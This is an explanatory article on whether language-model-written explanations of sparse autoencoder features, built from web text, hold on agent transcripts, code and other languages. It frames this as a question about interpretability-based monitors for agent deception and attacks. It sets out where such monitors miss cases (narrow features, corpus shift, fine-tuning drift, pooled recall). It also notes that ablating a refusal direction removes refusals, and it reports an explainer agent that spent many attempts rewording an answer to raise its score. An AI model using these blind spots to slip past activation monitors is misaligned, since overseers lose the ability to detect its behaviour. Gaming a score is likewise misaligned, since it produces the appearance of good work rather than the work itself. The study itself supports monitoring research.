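# Whether explanations of language-model features written on web text hold for agent transcripts, code and other languages

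## How features are found, explained and scored

A large language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each of its layers. Activations hold whatever the model has worked out about the text so far, but people can't read them directly. Interpretability researchers therefore break them into "features", each of which is on for some inputs and off for most, and have another language model write a short explanation of every feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) includes typical explanations, some fairly precise, such as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", and others much vaguer, such as "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts".

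Someone who runs a model as an agent, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, may want to monitor its activations for signs of deception or of a successful attack. They can use explanations to interpret the active features. But the model that wrote each explanation was given only a few dozen short passages, usually of ordinary written text, and the agent's input may be source code, tool output, Serbian, or a jailbreak prompt (text designed to bypass a model's safety training). How well an explanation holds for such input depends first on how researchers make and check it.

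### Activations and sparse autoencoders

Early work tried to explain single neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions and so has to overlay them, according to Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to pull the overlaid features apart. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the formulas for the SAEs they trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. An activation $x$ with $n$ entries passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

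$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. (In the Gemma SAEs, $\sigma$ leaves a number alone if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.) The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of $M$ fixed directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each direction is a feature, and its entry in $f(x)$ is how strongly it is on. In its basic form, training minimises

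$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding $x$, the second counts the features that are on, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Neither term has anything to do with meaning. Researchers hope that the cheapest way to rebuild activations from a few parts is to use parts that make sense to people, and often it is.

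An SAE rebuilds a model's activations imperfectly. EleutherAI, a research group, cites an SAE with 16 million features that was tested on GPT-4. When its developers replaced GPT-4's real activations at one point in the model with the SAE's output, the model's error rose as much as it would have if training compute had been cut by 90%. The features, and therefore their explanations, miss some of what the model computes.

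There are also too many features to explain by hand. An SAE with 131,000 features at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers gives about 5.5 million features for one mid-sized model. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) covers five models, and its widest SAEs have up to a million features each.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established the model for automating this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2 and then score its own explanations. Delphi, the open-source pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built at EleutherAI, does the same for SAE features at much lower cost. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated the cost for 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

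### From a corpus to an explanation

Delphi first runs the model over a corpus and records every feature's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a large dataset for training language models, split into 256-token sequences.

The choice of text affects which features can be explained, because the explainer needs examples where the feature activates. On that sample, 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE never activated, and 30% activated at most 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never activated.

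For each remaining feature, the pipeline collects 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, then marks the active tokens and lists the strength of each activation. It gives these to an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B in the original work) and asks for a concise description of what the passages share. One worked example in the prompt marks the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Using short passages keeps the cost down, but Paulo and colleagues expect the method to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

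The 40 passages shown to the explainer are traditionally the ones that activate the feature most strongly. These tend to look consistent, but they yield explanations that are too narrow. For one feature, the top examples led the explainer to describe a buffer that separates or protects things. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the explanation also covered "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This broader explanation was correct on 93% of test passages, compared with 74% for the narrow one.

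Sampling widely can also make an explanation worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the wider sample produced a vague explanation about prepositions and possession that scored 54%, close to chance, while the explanation from top examples scored 89%. Practice still varies. One of the explainer prompts on Neuronpedia, a public website for features, includes 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes.

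### Scoring an explanation

The last step is to test the explanation on passages the explainer was not given. In all the common methods, a second model, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict when the feature is on.

In *simulation*, the method of Bills and colleagues, a scorer uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. For example, EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Given the sentence "Please don't stop now", a good scorer would predict something like 0, 0, 9, 0. If the true activations are 0, 0, 7, 0, the correlation is perfect. The weakness is that the explanation "the word 'stop'" also gets a perfect score on this sentence, although it is too broad because it also covers bus stops.

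In *detection*, the scorer judges only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In Paulo and colleagues' prompt, the explanation is about American football positions, especially the tight end. The scorer should answer yes to a snippet about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no to one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

*Fuzzing* also works on tokens, but the scorer only answers yes or no. It sees passages with some words marked and says whether the right words are marked. The correct answer is yes when "tight end" is marked in the Gronkowski snippet, and no when "about" and "men" are marked in another football sentence.

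Detection and fuzzing scores are accuracies, so chance is 0.5 when there are equal numbers of on and off passages. Delphi's explanations had median scores of 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing in one of the group's experiments, and random explanations scored 0.51 on both. Human ratings of 81 of the explanations correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Scores from different methods can differ widely for a single feature. An explanation that begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and adds only a remark about tone scored 0.90 for fuzzing and 0.43 for detection, because it describes the right words but almost nothing about the passages they occur in.

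A high simulation score does not guarantee that an explanation predicts when a neuron activates. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. A model wrote sentences to fit each explanation, so the test did not depend on finding relevant text in a corpus. The neurons activated on 64% of these sentences. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday". Only half of the text that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. Simulation scores did not predict which explanations would pass (the correlation was −0.1), though all 300 scores lay in a narrow band at the top.

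Huang and colleagues also worked out why this can happen. Suppose a neuron is on only for "2000" and its explanation reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that is wrong. The score uses ten passages, five of them top-activating and five random, and only a random passage that happens to contain "2001" can expose the mistake. If a fraction $p$ of passages contain it, the chance of catching the error is

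$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

which comes to half a percent when one passage in a thousand mentions 2001. Delphi's tests are larger, with 100 off passages per feature. The same sum then gives roughly 10%, and one wrong answer among 200 would barely move the score. The argument doesn't depend on years. It covers any kind of input that is rare in the corpus, and for most web corpora that includes the JSON output of an agent's tools.

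### Which text the public pipelines use

The passages used to score an explanation almost always come from the same corpus as the passages used to write it. In Delphi, both come from the RedPajama-v2 sample. In Gemma Scope 2, both come from the distribution of text that Gemma 3 was trained on, which McDougall and colleagues say they use for all their evaluations unless they note otherwise. Bills and colleagues scored explanations on GPT-2's training corpus.

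Most people encounter these explanations on Neuronpedia. According to its *Introduction*, the site hosts features, activations and explanations for many models, along with newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which describe a whole activation in words. Each feature's page lists the dataset its examples come from. This is OpenWebText for a GPT-2 feature, the Pile for a feature in the small research model Pythia, and SlimPajama on another page. The examples for the base version of Gemma 3 27B also come from the Pile, in 392,802 passages of 256 tokens.

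The dashboard for the chat version of the same model uses chatbot conversations rather than web text, with 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from the LMSYS and OASST1 datasets. McDougall and colleagues also finished training the SAEs for the chat models on conversations, with user prompts from those datasets and replies from Gemma. Such conversations are closer to what a deployed model sees, but still rather different from the text an agent produces while working through a code repository. A monitor may have to work with explanations like the one on the chat model's sample page, which reads "levels of impact, difficulty, value" and has "No Scores" where a score would go.

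Paulo and colleagues compared two corpora and found little difference, with a median detection score of 0.74 using RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 using the Pile. This offers limited reassurance that the choice of corpus doesn't matter, because both are broad collections for training general-purpose models. Nearly all tests of explanation quality so far involve small or mid-sized open models reading similar text, so they provide only indirect evidence about anything other than general written text.

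### What switches a feature on and what it does

Everything above concerns a feature's input side, meaning the text that turns it on. A feature also affects what the model writes next, and this effect may not match the input side because an SAE uses separate weights for each. The encoder's weights determine when the feature is on, and the decoder's weights determine what it adds to the activation. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that pushes Gemma 2 9B towards words about reputation, but the text that turns it on has no simple description. Its input-side explanation got a detection score of 0.6.

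To find the output side, researchers intervene. They turn the feature up or down while the model runs and see which next words become more likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, did this with an agent called DAFI, which writes one explanation for each side and a third for the link between them. Of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B, 215 had explanations that passed the tests on both sides, and for 70.7% of those the two explanations did not mean the same thing. Most of the mismatches were natural associations. A feature that comes on for tourism promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia, and one that comes on for filenames promotes "open", "sort" and "docx". In about 7% of the 215 the researchers could establish no connection at all, as with a feature that comes on for "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". (A language model helped to sort the pairs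 and the researchers reviewed its work, so the exact percentages depend on some judgement.)

Liu and Deng explain a feature's effect on the model's output without using a corpus. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into next-word scores, which gives a list of the words the feature promotes. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features promote a coherent cluster of words, by thresholds they set after inspecting samples. When they switched such features off in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the score of the predicted word moved further than it did for comparison features in 88–100% of pairs. The method works only for features tied to particular words, but it is attractive for monitoring because the explanation doesn't depend on a choice of example text.

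This distinction matters in practice to someone watching an agent. An input-side explanation describes what sort of text the model is reading. The usual scores do not test the output-side question of whether the model is about to act on that text. When Huang and colleagues swapped the values of well-explained neurons between prompts, they found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their explanations implied.

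### Human experts and explainer agents

A one-shot explainer cannot test its explanation. An obvious improvement is to let it write its own test sentences, steer the model and revise the explanation, as a human researcher does. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent and compared it with Delphi and with human interpretability experts on Gemma 2 2B.

They had good reason to want something better. When they went through Delphi's explanations for 50 features by hand, 19 (38%) failed their criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described input patterns for what was really an output feature, two were plainly false and three were correct but close to unreadable. On the 27 features that all three methods explained, though, the scores came out like this:

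| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Best of the three on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 feature |
| Agent with tools | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 features |

The embedding score uses a small text-matching model to measure how similar the explanation is to passages where the feature is on. The experts nearly kept up on this score but fell behind on the two that need a language model to apply the explanation as a rule.

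For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% for detection, while the human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that more than 98% of activations are weaker and much noisier than the clean top examples, so an accurate explanation of them needs qualifications, which confuse the scorer.

The paper treats the result as weak evidence for a ceiling set by the features themselves, many of which may have no meaning that fits in one sentence. Its examples support another reading at least as well, that detection and fuzzing penalise accurate explanations if they are complicated. The agent's behaviour fits this second reading. In one run it stopped investigating and spent 45 attempts rewording its answer for a gain of 2%. It also rarely used its steering tool, since finding a feature's effect on output did not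 raise its score. The sample is small, and a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did all the automated explaining and scoring.

Other groups report that agents do help. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, found that an agent which tests competing hypotheses improves on one-shot explanations, also on Gemma 2. Their agent, DAFI, beat an earlier one, SAGE, by 91.4% to 78.3% on 100 features. They used a different measure, in which a model writes new prompts that should turn the feature on and near misses that should not, and the score combines the success rates on both. This tests the limits of an explanation much more strictly than random passages from a corpus do. But DAFI also revises its explanations against that same measure for up to ten rounds, which may account for part of its lead. So far, whether an agent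 beats the standard pipeline seems to depend mostly on which score the researchers use.

### Probes, AUROC and false positives

Monitors often skip explanations and use a probe, a simple classifier that someone trains to detect one named property. A linear probe computes

$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

from an activation $x$. To build one for deception, researchers collect passages with the labels "deceptive" and "honest", record the activations, and fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $g(x)$ comes out high for the first group and low for the second. The monitor raises an alarm when $g(x)$ passes a threshold. Apart from the final step $\sigma$, this is the same calculation that an SAE encoder performs for one feature. With an SAE the direction comes first and somebody has to work out what it means. With a probe the meaning comes first, in the form of labels, and the risk is that the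 weights latch on to something else that happened to separate the two groups.

Probes can also find signal in almost any set of neurons. Huang and colleagues fitted probes to sets of 16 neurons whose explanations matched a concept, and got an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 neurons picked at random.

The usual figure of merit for a probe is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one:

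$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(g(x^{+}) > g(x^{-})\big)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold and does not account for how rare positive cases are, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless in practice. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags at a given threshold.

EleutherAI tested feature explanations by having Llama 3.1 8B read them and predict which features of an SAE were on at the last token of a passage. The AUROC was 0.82. The model identified 42% of the features that were on and wrongly flagged about 10% of those that were off. But only around 50 of the 131,000 features were on at a time, so it made about 13,000 false detections for about 21 correct ones, or roughly 600 to 1.

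Those passages came from RedPajama-v2, the same corpus as the explanations. A distribution shift is any difference between the text used to make an explanation or a probe and the text it is applied to, and none of the scores above measures what happens under a large one. OpenAI, which developed the method, warned in its 2023 summary of the GPT-2 work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on text unlike the original corpus, because they describe a correlation and leave out the mechanism behind it.

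## Why an explanation that fits one kind of text can fail on another

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found that a neuron could seem to mean one thing in one collection of text and something quite different in another. They studied BERT, an early language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. For neuron 221 in its last layer, they looked up the questions from the website Quora that activated it most. Three of the top questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles.

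They then ran the same model on sentences from Wikipedia, and this time the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described somebody taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear explanation and no reason to doubt it.

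### How common the illusion was

To test whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora (the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences and the novels) through BERT. For 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions in activation space, they showed annotators the ten sentences with the highest activation in one corpus and asked whether these had anything in common. They added 29 sets of ten random sentences as a control. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

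Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, against 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct ones across the four corpora. Patterns also appeared in 82% of the sets for random directions, which is a problem because random directions aren't expected to mean anything.

Part of the cause is that each corpus covers a narrow slice of English. A simple classifier could use a sentence's activation to identify its corpus with high accuracy. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. People are also good at seeing patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, and another found 1.6.

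Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. Start from any activation, move along the direction, and the nearby sentences are more and more often about mathematics.
- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction too, but it works only in the region of activation space that one corpus occupies.
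- A *local* concept is just a cluster of similar sentences. No direction leads steadily towards more of them.

Only a global concept supports an explanation that holds for all text, and ten top-activating sentences look much the same in all three cases. To test whether BERT has global concepts, the group sorted each corpus into five equal parts by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one part to the next. Five numbers in random order rise or fall steadily with probability $2/5!$, or 1.7%. Within a single corpus, 23–30% of the neuron and word pairs passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four. That is still far more than chance would give (about one in 13 million, if the corpora were independent), so global directions do exist, but most trends found in one corpus didn't hold across the other three.

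### From BERT neurons to SAE features

The trouble with corpora carries over to SAEs directly, since explainers still usually work from examples in one corpus.

The figure of 2.5 patterns for BERT neurons does not carry over to SAE features. Every sentence gets some score on a BERT neuron, so there are always ten top-scoring sentences, however weak the response. An SAE feature is off for most inputs, and in a corpus without its concept it should mostly yield no examples, which is less misleading than ten bad ones. Researchers also designed SAEs to separate the unrelated meanings that are mixed in a single neuron. The BERT study used one activation per sentence, from the last layer, and checked two earlier layers only informally, whereas SAE features are on or off at each token.

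*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), though, reports a result similar to the one for random directions. SAEs whose encoder or decoder was never trained still produced features that a standard explainer and scorer rated as interpretable. So a sensible explanation is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model uses.

### Four ways to fail

An explanation of an SAE feature can fail because the feature is narrower or broader than the explanation, or because it has a different role in the model than the explanation suggests. There may also be no feature for the concept. Nearly all the measurements below come from English web text or chatbot conversations, so they show what can go wrong on code and agent transcripts, but not how often.

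Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, built a set of tests that can tell some of these failures apart. These are the average scores of Neuronpedia's explanations for two SAEs of different sizes on Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | What it tests | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written to fit the explanation turns the feature on | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Responsiveness | Whether the feature is stronger in natural text that contains the concept | 0.67 | 0.64 |
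| Purity | Whether strong activations are confined to the concept | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | Whether adjusting the feature brings the concept into the model's output | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Clarity and responsiveness are both $|2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1|$, so a score of 0 is chance. A clarity of 0.43 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and 0.29 to about 0.65. Puri and colleagues took their natural text from the Pile, so these scores are for a familiar kind of text.

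### The feature is narrower than its explanation

A feature that covers only part of what its explanation describes typically has low clarity but good purity. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a feature is on for the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is "belt". The explanation looks right because nearly every strong activation involves a belt, but the feature stays off when a new sentence mentions a belt worn with trousers. This is the dangerous kind of error for a monitor, because nothing draws attention to what the feature missed.

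The gaps in what a feature responds to can be arbitrary. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave interpretability experts a tool for inspecting features of Gemma 2 9B. One expert found a feature that activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation looked faithful on its own, and the expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two features side by side.

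Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on text that a more specific feature covers. It follows from how researchers train SAEs. The training loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, so if a feature for "algebra" already supplies most of what a feature for "maths" would add, leaving the "maths" feature off lowers the loss. Someone reading the general feature's top-activating examples can't see where it fails to activate.

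*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often features fail to activate on text that should activate them. GPT-4.1 mini was given 15 examples of text that activated a feature, but no explanation of the feature, and wrote ten similar texts. Among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples, so poorly written texts do not explain the failures.

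About one well-scored feature in sixteen was unreliable even on new texts that imitated its own examples. This figure probably understates the problem, because only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features were common enough, and stable enough on short snippets, to test, and because the new texts copied the style of the Pile. Tian and colleagues also found that wider SAEs, which people use to capture rarer concepts, have less sensitive features on average.

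A feature that is active on text in one language can be completely inactive in another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) includes a feature that is most active on "living room" in English translations and off for French. Researchers have since measured miss rates for Serbian, which the next section covers.

Explanations also come out too broad because people and models use the same stock phrases. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) checked 722 features that human experts had explained, and found that 82.1% shared their explanation with at least one other feature. The explanation "plural nouns" was used for 101 of them. Some of that repetition is harmless, because the features came from two models and many layers, and each layer may well have its own feature for plurals. But when several features in one layer are all explained as "plural nouns",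 a reader can't tell which plural nouns each one covers.

### The feature is broader than its explanation

The opposite failure produces false alarms. Puri and colleagues found a feature that reacts strongly to "each" but also to many general, unrelated words. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) has another example in its title. On web text, such a feature may seem to respond only to what its explanation describes if its other triggers are rare there, but it may activate constantly in a different setting. For instance, a feature for an unusual string of punctuation in web pages might activate throughout a log file.

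In extreme cases, a feature has no coherent pattern even on familiar text. The three experts in Kim and colleagues' study judged 45–51% of 16,384 features to be well explained, and attributed most of the rest (43–46% of the total) to noise in the feature itself. These percentages are rough because each expert categorised only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the others, often wrongly. One of the researchers also identified noisy features with a language model's help, and a rule based on automated scores alone passed 58% of them as well explained. Filtering explanations by score will therefore let many noisy features through.

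One expert wanted to type in their own text and see whether a feature activated, but the tool did not support this. Such a test is the obvious check for anyone planning to use an explanation on new material.

### The feature has a different role

An explanation based on the text that turns a feature on often doesn't match what the feature does, as Liu and colleagues found. Faithfulness, which tests for this, has much the lowest scores in the table. To calculate it, Puri and colleagues had the model continue random passages with the feature at various strengths, and another model judged how many continuations contained the concept. With $R_0$ as the share when the feature is switched off and $R_{\max}$ as the best share at any strength,

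$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

If a concept appears in 10% of continuations without the feature and in 25% at the best setting, faithfulness is $0.15/0.90$, or about 0.17. This was the average for the smaller SAE, so adjusting a typical feature adds only a little of the concept described in its explanation.

This is partly a limit of the test, because a feature can affect the output without making the model mention the concept, and the formula doesn't count suppression. Still, a monitor that uses the explanation to predict what the model will do next is relying on the weakest of the four scores. The problem gets worse on a different kind of text, because a feature can have opposite effects in different contexts, as later tests on agents show.

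### The SAE has no feature for the concept

All of this assumes that there is a feature to explain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random numbers each SAE started from. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

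Many of the unshared features had poor explanations, so losing them may not matter much, but some had good ones. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest match in a second SAE was a feature for short fragments inside longer words, often in other languages, which scored 0.56. The matching is strict and pairs features one to one, so it could have missed several features that together covered the citations. Still, someone using the second SAE to look for court citations might have found nothing, and would have been wrong to conclude that the model doesn't recognise them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a missing feature may only mean that the layer, the size of the SAE or the training data was wrong.

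### What the SAE was trained on

An SAE has a fixed number of features, and the text that researchers train it on largely decides how it uses them. Suppose a candidate feature would be on for a fraction $p$ of the training tokens and would cut the squared error by $\delta$ each time. Including it lowers the average loss by roughly

$$p\,(\delta - \lambda)$$

A concept that is a hundred times rarer than another needs a hundred times the net benefit per token where it appears to get its own feature. On web text, an instruction to build a bomb is much rarer than a news story about one.

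Refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, is a good test case because researchers can locate it without an SAE. They subtract the model's average activation at the end of harmless instructions from its average at the end of harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the activations stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. A useful SAE ought to have a feature close to this direction.

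In 2024 researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model. One was trained on the Pile and the other on chatbot conversations, with 400 million tokens each and everything else kept the same. The conversation SAE had a feature that was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The researchers needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to match the refusal direction as well as a single feature from the conversation SAE did. The Pile SAE's closest feature seemed to be about harm in general, and was often active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists". Removing it from the model was also less effective at getting past refusals.

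The usual measures of quality gave little hint that the Pile-trained SAE lacked a proper feature for refusal. On conversations, it accounted for 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat-trained SAE.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before any chatbot training. An SAE trained on the base model with conversations came closer to the refusal direction than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. Here, the text mattered more than the version of the model. However, the experiment used one tiny model with one SAE per dataset, and a much wider SAE trained on the Pile might have captured refusal. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trained SAEs on medical text, similarly argues that SAEs trained on broad text learn generic features and that specialised text needs its own SAEs.

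Web text is not always a poor choice. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text generated by the models themselves, hoping to avoid material the models had never learned. They measured how many features two SAEs share when only the random starting point differs. On Pythia 2.8B, a base model, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% for SAEs trained on the FLAN instruction dataset. But on each of five other models, training on the Pile gave slightly more stable features than training on the model's own text. The models had presumably seen plenty of web text and few instructions in FLAN's format. If that explains the results, an SAE for an agent should be trained on agent transcripts only if the model has learned to produce them, which is true of most models deployed as agents.

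### What changes when the model is fine-tuned

Developers turn a base model into a chat model or an agent by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Since training an SAE takes a lot of compute, people often reuse the base model's SAE and its explanations on the fine-tuned model. Researchers disagree somewhat about how safe this is, mainly because they have measured different things.

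The encouraging evidence concerns how well SAEs reconstruct activations. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral 7B with the output of an SAE trained on the base version. The model predicted text from the Pile nearly as well as it did with an SAE trained on the chat version, although more features were active at a time. A small Qwen model gave similar results. The first-generation Gemma 2B did not, and its weights had changed unusually far in fine-tuning. The SAEs also failed badly on fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks, so the researchers left these out of most tests. Briefly retraining the base SAE, on 5 million tokens instead of 800 million, fixed this. They didn't check whether the features still meant the same thing.

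Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did look at individual features in *Feature Drift*. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using web text, and confirmed that the SAEs transfer fairly well. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of variance the SAEs failed to explain by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2–3%. The change of text again had a larger effect than the change of model.

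Galichin and colleagues then ran the same web text through both versions of each model and selected the tokens where the activations differed most, 13–17% of the total. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Their SAEs allow 100 active features per token, so the two versions shared only about 18 to 67. The SAE could still reconstruct the chat model's activations, but often with different features. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

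Their case study was also about refusal, in Gemma 2 2B. For both the base model and the chat model, they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. A direction built from the chat model's 64 features controlled refusal. Removing it reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the direction built from the base model's features left the share at about 70%. Some of the difference may come from formatting, since the chat model read each instruction inside its chat template and the base model did not.

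The Qwen experiment is more consistent with this than it first seems. An SAE trained on web text could capture enough of refusal to control it, but only by combining dozens of features. Even 64 features gave a direction with a cosine similarity of just 0.51 to the true one (1 would be a perfect match). No single feature's explanation would have led a reader to that direction, and an explanation written from the base model's web text would describe what the features did before fine-tuning gave them a role in refusal.

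Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found the same split between activations and features. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, arithmetic, refusals and tool calls, and compared the model before and after on the same text. The table gives the cosine similarity at layer 22 of 26, at the end of training:

| Fine-tuned on | Training examples | Activations | SAE features |
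|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra presents the activations as nearly unchanged, but a cosine similarity of 0.96 still implies a sizable difference. Two vectors of equal magnitude with a cosine similarity of $c$ differ by $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ of that magnitude, which is 28% when $c$ is 0.96. A shift of that size can easily push many features across the thresholds that decide whether they are on. Some of the features that changed had no apparent connection to the task.

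The tool-calling row comes closest here to evidence about agents, but it is weak evidence, with only 13 test examples. Even so, 50 training examples were enough to shift the features noticeably. Features in earlier layers changed less in every task, and after the same 2,000 examples of logical inference, feature similarity at layer 7 was still 0.874. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found a similar pattern in Dream 7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on its base version worked on the fine-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest.

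A reused SAE may therefore describe the fine-tuned model's activations well enough while the old explanations go out of date. Anyone relying on an explanation would first have to check it against new examples from the fine-tuned model.

### How an average hides the failure

Even a test that includes unfamiliar text can miss all this if it reports a single number. Take an invented feature with the explanation "requests to delete files". Its recall is the share of passages fitting the explanation on which the feature is actually on, or one minus the miss rate. Suppose that recall is 0.92 on English prose, 0.50 on code and 0.30 on other languages, and that the test corpus is 95% prose, 4% code and 1% other languages. The pooled recall is

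$$0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.04 \times 0.50 + 0.01 \times 0.30 \approx 0.90$$

The feature misses half of the cases in code, but its pooled recall is only two points below its recall on prose. Even if it missed every case in code, its pooled recall would still be 0.88. If the same feature is used to monitor a coding agent whose input is 30% prose, 60% code and 10% other languages, its recall is 0.61.

A larger test of the same kind wouldn't help much. Of 100 passages from this corpus that fit the explanation, about four would be code, and a feature that fails to activate on half of such code passages would still activate on all four one time in sixteen. Estimating recall on code to within ten percentage points takes about 100 fitting code passages. Getting that many by random sampling would take about 2,500 fitting passages, so it makes more sense to collect code directly.

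The standard detection test takes its positive passages from those that activated the feature, so code that fits the explanation but leaves the feature off can appear only by chance, among the negatives. Checking for false positives does not replace checking for these misses. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a study of SAEs on images, warns that a feature may stay off for unfamiliar inputs and still detect its concept poorly.

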